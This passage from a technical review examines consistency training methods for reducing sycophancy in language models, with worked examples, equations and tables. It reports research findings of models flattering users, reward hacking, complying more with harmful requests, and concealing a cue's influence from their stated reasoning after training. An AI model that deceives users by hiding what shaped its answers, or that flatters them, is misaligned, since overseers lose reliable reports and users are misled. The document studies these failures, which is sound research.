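In BCT, the model learns from text that it wrote before it saw the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model respond to the prompt with the cue and correct what it writes. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and scores each token of the response:

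$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_T is the frozen copy, and y_{<t} is the response so far. Suppose the user suggests B and the model writes "B" with 60% probability, while the copy, which hasn't seen the suggestion, gives it 10%. Then δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "B" less likely. The model gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes, so the feedback changes as the model improves.

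Three open models chose the user's wrong answer an average of 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after training with the on-policy method. The models sometimes chose those answers even without a suggestion. Subtracting that rate leaves 1% to 3% for the on-policy method, about half as much as for BCT.

The new method also did less damage to other abilities. On three general tests, BCT lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy method kept them within about 7 points of their starting level. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the on-policy method used four responses per prompt and BCT used one, and Han's description of BCT doesn't include the ordinary instructions that Chua's group mixed in to protect general abilities. On-policy training also took longer, about 48 hours in total for the three models, compared with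 2.5 hours for BCT.

The on-policy models resisted about 99% of the time when an attacker trained to defeat each model sent disguised requests. For BCT, the abstract reports 87%, but the results section implies about 95%.

Both methods compare whole responses, which is more than reducing sycophancy requires. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue. If the model gives that answer in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it, training penalizes responses that give it until the rates agree. The model can still mention the cue in its reasoning, whereas BCT can teach it to stop mentioning a cue that still influences its answer.

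### What can go out of date

Companies often change how they want a model to respond, for example by deciding that it should be more direct. Training on a fixed set of example answers then teaches the model the old policy. Irpan and colleagues call this *specification staleness* and argue that consistency training avoids it because the model writes new target answers each time. In a summary of their work, they say their experiments don't capture this advantage. Companies still have to repeat the training after each policy change.

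They also expected fresh answers to protect a model's abilities, but the evidence is mixed. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo badly damaged Gemini 2.5 Flash, but training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, did not do comparable harm. The model trained on those refusals answered more of the harmless requests than the BCT model.

The choice of pairs can still go out of date, because people decide which cues the model should ignore, and new target answers don't update that decision. If a company first wants its chatbot to ignore users' stated preferences about tone and later wants it to respect them, every pair built on the old rule becomes wrong, even if the target answers are recent.

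The target answers can also be wrong from the start. If a model answers 5 to "What is 2 + 2?" and the user correctly suggests 4, BCT trains it to keep answering 5. In a published example from Han's study, a user suggests option D, which should be wrong because the dataset is meant to contain only wrong suggestions. But the model also chooses D on the clean prompt, so training reinforces D. Either the model or the answer key is wrong, and comparing the model's answers to the two prompts can't show which.

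Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. For harmful requests, they reduced this risk by keeping only those that the model refused when asked plainly. Filtering quiz questions this way would require an answer key, which BCT is meant to do without. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it in models that they had deliberately made sycophantic.

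Making a wrong answer consistent still has some value. Chua and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful if it lets people predict what the model will do on other inputs, and a model that makes the same mistake whoever is asking is easier to predict. But this consistency doesn't help someone who wants the right answer.

### Which side of a pair to trust

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) group prompts that test the same thing in different forms, and treat the prompts with checkable answers as the trusted side. A program can grade the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A language model has to judge responses to the open-ended prompts, so training can reward bad answers that the judge mistakenly rates highly.

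A common way to make a model consistent is to penalize any difference in error between the two forms. If R₁ is the error on the checkable prompts and R₂ the error on the open ones, the gradient of this penalty is proportional to

$$(R_1-R_2)(\nabla R_1-\nabla R_2).$$

Suppose the error is 10% on checkable prompts and 40% on open ones. The penalty falls to zero if the open error drops to 10% or if the checkable error rises to 40%, and its gradient pushes in both directions at once. The penalty that Garg's group used for identity terms has the same symmetry.

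Wang and colleagues use the checkable prompts as an *anchor*. Their penalty is (R₂ − sg[R₁])², where the stop-gradient again keeps training from closing the gap by making the anchor worse. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model with each penalty and with neither. For new prompts, the table lists accuracy and then the share of groups in which the model got every form right.

| Subject | No penalty | Symmetric penalty | Anchored penalty |
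|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.0% / 13.7% | 62.3% / 8.8% | 88.2% / 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning | 62.7% / 14.7% | 53.1% / 3.7% | 80.7% / 47.8% |
| Mathematics | 82.3% / 40.7% | 83.2% / 42.5% | 88.5% / 61.1% |

The symmetric penalty did harm in safety and moral reasoning but not in mathematics, where a program can grade most of the prompts. This fits the explanation, although the figures combine both forms, so they don't directly show that the checkable side got worse.

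The anchored penalty has its own drawback, because it also lowers scores on the open prompts when they are higher than the anchor's score. That is useful if the model got those scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes, but not if its open answers really are better.

BCT and ACT already treat the two sides of a pair unequally, since both hold the clean side fixed because it contains no cue. Wang and colleagues trust their anchor for a different reason, which is that a program can check its answer. The anchor offers some protection against training a model to repeat its own mistakes, but it again requires correct answers, so it is hard to use on questions that no program can grade, such as whether an essay is good.

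## What is lost when the ignored cue carries information

Training a model to ignore users' opinions makes sense if those opinions are unrelated to the right answer, but they often contain information about it. Someone who asks why their car won't start and suspects the battery may have heard the starter click, and a nurse who suspects a drug reaction has seen the patient.

Suppose a model by itself answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The user is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the model's.

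| Model's own answer | User's opinion | Share of questions | A model that ignores the user | A model that weighs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | right | right |
| wrong | right | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | wrong | right |
| right | wrong | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | right | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | wrong | wrong |

When the two opinions differ, the user's is right in 32 of 44 cases, so a model that weighs both will side with the user. That model is right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained to ignore the user.

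Here, weighing both opinions amounts to copying the user, because the model is equally uncertain about every question. A model whose confidence tracks its accuracy can do better. Suppose it is certain and correct on a fifth of the questions and guesses on the rest, so that it is still right 60% of the time on its own. If it keeps its own answers on that fifth and follows the user on the rest, it is right 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 84% of the time.

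If a test includes only wrong suggestions, only the last two rows of the table apply. The model that ignores the user is then right on 12 of every 20 questions, and the model that weighs both is right on none, so the test ranks the worse model first. Training data with only wrong suggestions also fail to show what is lost by ignoring the user, because they contain no question on which listening would have helped. Irpan and colleagues used only wrong suggestions for both training and testing.

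The accuracy lost by ignoring the user's opinion depends on how much the user knows. If the user were right only 55% of the time, the model would do best to keep its own answer whenever they disagreed, so ignoring the user would not reduce accuracy. A user who got their opinion from the same model may also add no information.

### Correct and wrong suggestions lose influence together

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model can still benefit from correct suggestions after consistency training. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, attention matching, and rate matching, which compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". The suggestion was correct for 239 of them.

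*Harmful-cue following* is the share of questions a model gets right without a suggestion on which a wrong suggestion makes it give the suggested answer. *Helpful-cue following* is the share of questions it gets wrong without a suggestion on which a correct suggestion makes it answer correctly. The researchers call a method *selective* if it clearly reduces harmful-cue following and reduces helpful-cue following by no more than half as much.

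None of the methods selectively reduced how often the models followed wrong suggestions. Averaged over several cue wordings and positions, the rate of following correct suggestions fell by 1.1 to 1.4 times as many percentage points as the rate of following wrong ones, except for BCT on Llama, which barely reduced the latter. The models followed correct suggestions more often before training, so that rate could fall further. Relative to their starting values, the two rates usually fell by similar amounts.

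Those measures use different questions, so the researchers also compared correct and wrong suggestions on the same questions. They used questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, both before and after training. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer.

| Method | Gemma, correct suggestion | Gemma, wrong suggestion | Llama, correct suggestion | Llama, wrong suggestion |
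|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention matching | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Before ACT, a correct suggestion rescued Gemma on 66% of the questions it would otherwise have missed. Afterwards it did so on 9%.

This test is demanding because correct and wrong suggestions have the same wording. A model can distinguish them only by recognizing the right answer when someone suggests it, and the small gap between 66% and 58% shows that the original models could do this only slightly. The training therefore mostly removed indiscriminate agreement. The suggestions in the training data were also right only 20% of the time, no better than guessing among four or five options, so learning to disregard them was reasonable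 given those examples. It becomes harmful when the model also disregards suggestions from better-informed users.

BCT also trained the models directly against some correct suggestions. Of the 239 questions with a correct suggestion, the target answer was wrong on 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

### Attempts to make the training selective

Gupta and colleagues tried two other kinds of target for BCT. One treats the user as right with a fixed probability r and combines this with the model's own uncertainty. If the model leans 60 to 40 towards "yes" and a user with r = 0.8 says "no", the target is "no" with probability

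$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2}\approx 73\%.$$

This is the calculation from the worked example, since 32/44 is also 73%. The other kind of target uses the answer key to keep the model's right answers, correct its wrong ones when the user is right, and drop the remaining questions.

On Gemma, ordinary BCT lowered helpful-cue following by 38 points and harmful-cue following by 30. The drops were 28 and 19 points with r = 0.8, and 24 and 23 with the answer key. Both changes mostly weakened the training. On Llama, neither clearly reduced harmful-cue following. But the r = 0.8 test wasn't a fair trial of the idea, because that setting meant treating suggestions as 80% reliable when they were right 20% of the time.

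The models also hadn't learned to ignore suggestions wherever they appeared. When a wrong suggestion came first, as in training, ACT cut Gemma's rate of following it from 49% to about 4%. When the same suggestion came at the end of the prompt, the rate fell only from 88% to about 80%. BCT also worked on suggestions at the end if the training suggestions appeared in varied positions, but Gemma's rate of following helpful cues then fell by 67 percentage points instead of 38.

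The way the models process suggestions may explain why training reduces the influence of right and wrong ones alike. In both models, a few attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, carry the suggested letter to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they had without a suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training therefore seems to weaken the signal carrying the letter the user named, without adding a check on whether that letter is right.

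These small models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, while BCT and rate matching were designed for models that reason first. But Gupta and colleagues cite *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which used a target equivalent to BCT's on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Those models also agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

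A different objective may avoid the problem. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) made the user's suggestion correct half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers, whatever the user had suggested. Its models maintained their performance when the suggestion was right. Unlike BCT, this approach needs an answer key.

### The cost of one answer for several versions of an input

A theorem from robotics gives a lower bound on what is lost by requiring a model to give the same answer to different versions of an input. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, 2026) studies models that predict what a robot's camera will see after a command. A command can give either the position a joint should reach or the change from its current position. For a joint at 30 degrees, "go to 45 degrees" and "move 15 degrees further" are the same command.

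A model trained on the first form picked the right command from 32 candidates 53.1% of the time, but only 15.4% of the time when the researchers wrote the same commands in the second form. The model is clearly over-sensitive to the change in form, and the obvious remedy is to require the same prediction for both forms. The theorem describes what is lost under such a requirement when one version of an input is more informative than another.

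Let φ₁, …, φ_K be different presentations of the same situation. Let R(φ_v) be the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve from presentation v alone, where the loss is −log of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let R_inv be the lowest loss for a predictor that must give the same prediction for every presentation. Then

$$R_{\text{inv}}-\min_v R(\varphi_v)\;\geq\;\max_v R(\varphi_v)-\min_v R(\varphi_v).$$

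The right-hand side is the gap between the least and the most informative presentation. The result follows because a predictor that treats all presentations alike can use only the information they share. The least informative presentation contains all of that shared information, so the predictor can't do better than one that sees only that presentation.

The information lost can also exceed the gap. If one camera sees the left half of a table and another sees the right half, the two may be equally informative, which makes the gap zero. But a predictor that must treat their pictures alike loses most of what either one shows, because the pictures have little in common.

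Karim and Chlon use the theorem to test whether a rewriting changes what the model is told. The test has two parts:

- The versions must be equally good for predicting the outcome. If they aren't, the requirement has a cost that no training method can avoid.
- If each version can be reconstructed from the other, the requirement costs nothing in principle. Reconstruction isn't always necessary, because a version may leave out something irrelevant, such as how many full turns a wheel has made.

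Both parts have to account for everything the model receives. Using the commands alone, the researchers could only partly reconstruct one form from the other (R² = 0.757, where 1 is perfect). Adding the robot's current position raised R² to 0.996. Testing the commands alone would have wrongly suggested that rewriting them loses information.

The test rejected three of the four changes considered, including a switch between two cameras. The actual next picture had an average rank of 6.6 among the model's candidates with one camera and 23.3 with the other. Requiring the model to make the same prediction from both would throw away information from the better camera.

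Even a change that passes can reduce accuracy in practice, because the theorem describes the best possible predictor and real models fall short of it. Training on both forms of command raised accuracy on the second form from 15.4% to 40.1% but lowered it on the first from 53.1% to 44.3%.

The paper doesn't discuss users' opinions, so applying the theorem to them is an analogy. The two presentations would be the same question with and without the user's opinion. The opinion can't be reconstructed from the question alone, so the requirement leaves the lowest possible loss unchanged only if the opinion doesn't help predict the right answer. That condition held for the suggestions that Chua and colleagues chose at random, but it doesn't hold in the yes-or-no example. The lowest possible loss there is 0.97 bits per question without the user's opinion and 0.70 with it, so a model that ignores the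 opinion does at least 0.27 bits worse than the best model that uses it.

The analogy is limited because the theorem's baseline is a predictor that makes the best use of the user's opinion, which a sycophantic model doesn't do. If users are right 55% of the time and the model always agrees with them, training it to ignore them raises its accuracy from 55% to 60%, even though a better model could still learn something from what they say.

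### Why a consistent fault survives

Consistency training can also strengthen a model's existing faults. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods. Besides BCT and ACT, these included training a model on its most confident answer, on answers that agreed across formats, and on its own revised drafts. The last two columns show the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points.

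| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% of 175 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment: broad misbehavior after training on narrow bad examples | 72% of 160 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation: relying on an accidental pattern in the data | 50% of 173 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

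The proposed explanation is that consistency training favors whatever a model does most reliably. Suppose researchers ask a model each question in two formats and keep the answers only if both show a fault or neither does. If the fault appears independently in 30% of answers, both show it 9% of the time and neither does 49% of the time. The fault then appears in 9/58, or about 16%, of the answers the model trains on. If it appears in 80% of answers to begin with, it appears in 64/68, or about 94%, of the training answers.

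The sycophantic models followed a rigid template of agreement and praise, while the reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. Africa and Mani compared the training answers that two Llama models of different sizes produced for the same prompts. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

A control experiment supports part of this explanation. Training models on their own most likely answers, without choosing among several, still reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 4.2 points when the method picked the most confident answer and by 7.8 when the model revised its drafts. Much of the drop in reward hacking therefore came from further training on the model's own text, while selecting or revising answers seems to have strengthened sycophancy.

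BCT and ACT don't select among answers, so they need another explanation. Africa and Mani say the sycophantic models' answers to clean prompts often already contained the fault, which training then copied. But the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no opinion to agree with, so it isn't obvious what a sycophantic answer would be.

The sycophantic models were trained on examples in which users gave correct answers to such problems and the model confirmed them. Every reply in these examples was accurate, yet the models went on to confirm wrong answers too. A model can learn to agree with users if they are always right in its training data, and to ignore them if they are always wrong. Neither kind of data gives it practice in judging an opinion.

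The danger of amplified sycophancy looks smaller for ordinary chatbots. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but in the versions trained to follow instructions it fell by only 0.2 points. That fits the improvements Irpan and colleagues found in models whose clean answers were mostly sound. A more widespread side effect was greater compliance with harmful requests. Scores on a test of this compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

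### Matching outcomes instead of whole answers

If an opinion still influences a model's answer, the reader should at least be able to see that it did. BCT works against this because its target answers never mention an opinion. Imran and colleagues found that when a cue switched a model's answer towards the suggested option, the model mentioned the cue less often after BCT than before. The training had therefore hidden some of the influence it failed to remove.

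Their alternative, rate matching, looks only at the final answer, so mentioning the cue costs the model nothing. If p is the share of responses that give the suggested answer with the cue, and p₀ the share without it, the reward for a response to the prompt with the cue is

$$r=-(p-p_0)(y-p),$$

where y is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With p = 40% and p₀ = 5%, a response that gives the suggested answer gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other gets +0.14. As the two rates approach each other, both rewards shrink to zero.

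When Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b were trained to resist a misleading argument, BCT reduced the influence of that cue more than rate matching did. On five kinds of cue that weren't in the training data, rate matching did as well as BCT on Llama and better on gpt-oss, where BCT had no clear effect. Models trained with rate matching mentioned cues about as often as before, except that one of them mentioned the trained cue less.

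The measure counts as a mention any text that the model wouldn't normally write without the cue, even indirect references that someone checking the answers might not notice.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a smaller benefit. According to the original logs, the misleading argument changed the answer on 65% of questions before rate matching and about 14% after it. In the repeat, it still changed the answer on 36% after matching. They suspect that several technical differences explain the gap, including how they combined the trained weights with the original model.

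Rate matching uses the rate without the cue as its target whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so it doesn't make a model selective. It also takes a lot of compute, since it needed 256 responses to each question.

### The case for consistency all the same

Pres and colleagues argue for training models to be consistent, mainly for practical reasons, though they cite the finding that such training can amplify sycophancy. People often find it easier to say how two answers should be related than what either should be. Checking whether two answers agree is also easier than writing a correct one, so a language model can do much of the checking without an answer key.

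Consistency can also require answers to differ. For example, a model that accepts a statement should reject any statement that contradicts it. Another requirement is that a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Training for this needs correct answers, but it would help with the yes-or-no questions, where the best model had to identify the fifth of the answers it could give with high confidence.

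For sycophancy, though, they do require the same answer to two prompts that are "semantically equivalent but differ in revealed user preference". This works when a user hopes to hear that a poem is good, because the hope doesn't change the poem. The nurse's suspicion adds information about the patient, so the prompts with and without it aren't equivalent, and the requirement shouldn't apply. Someone still has to decide before training which opinions add information. If a language model decides, its mistakes become part of the specification.

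The paper leaves open when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes it harmfully rigid, and it doesn't call for perfect consistency. It treats some loss of accuracy as acceptable if people can then predict and audit what the model does.

Ignoring the user's opinion also does less harm when the user can combine the model's answer with that opinion. In the yes-or-no example, a model that copies the user is right 80% of the time, but the user learns nothing from it. An independent answer is informative because the user is right 86% of the time when it agrees with them and 73% when it disagrees. If the model also marks the fifth of its answers that it is certain of, the user can accept those, keep their own opinion on the rest, and be right 84% of the time, even though the model never received their opinion. Accuracy is still lost for anyone who sees only the model's answer,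 such as a program that acts on it automatically or a colleague who doesn't know what the user thought.
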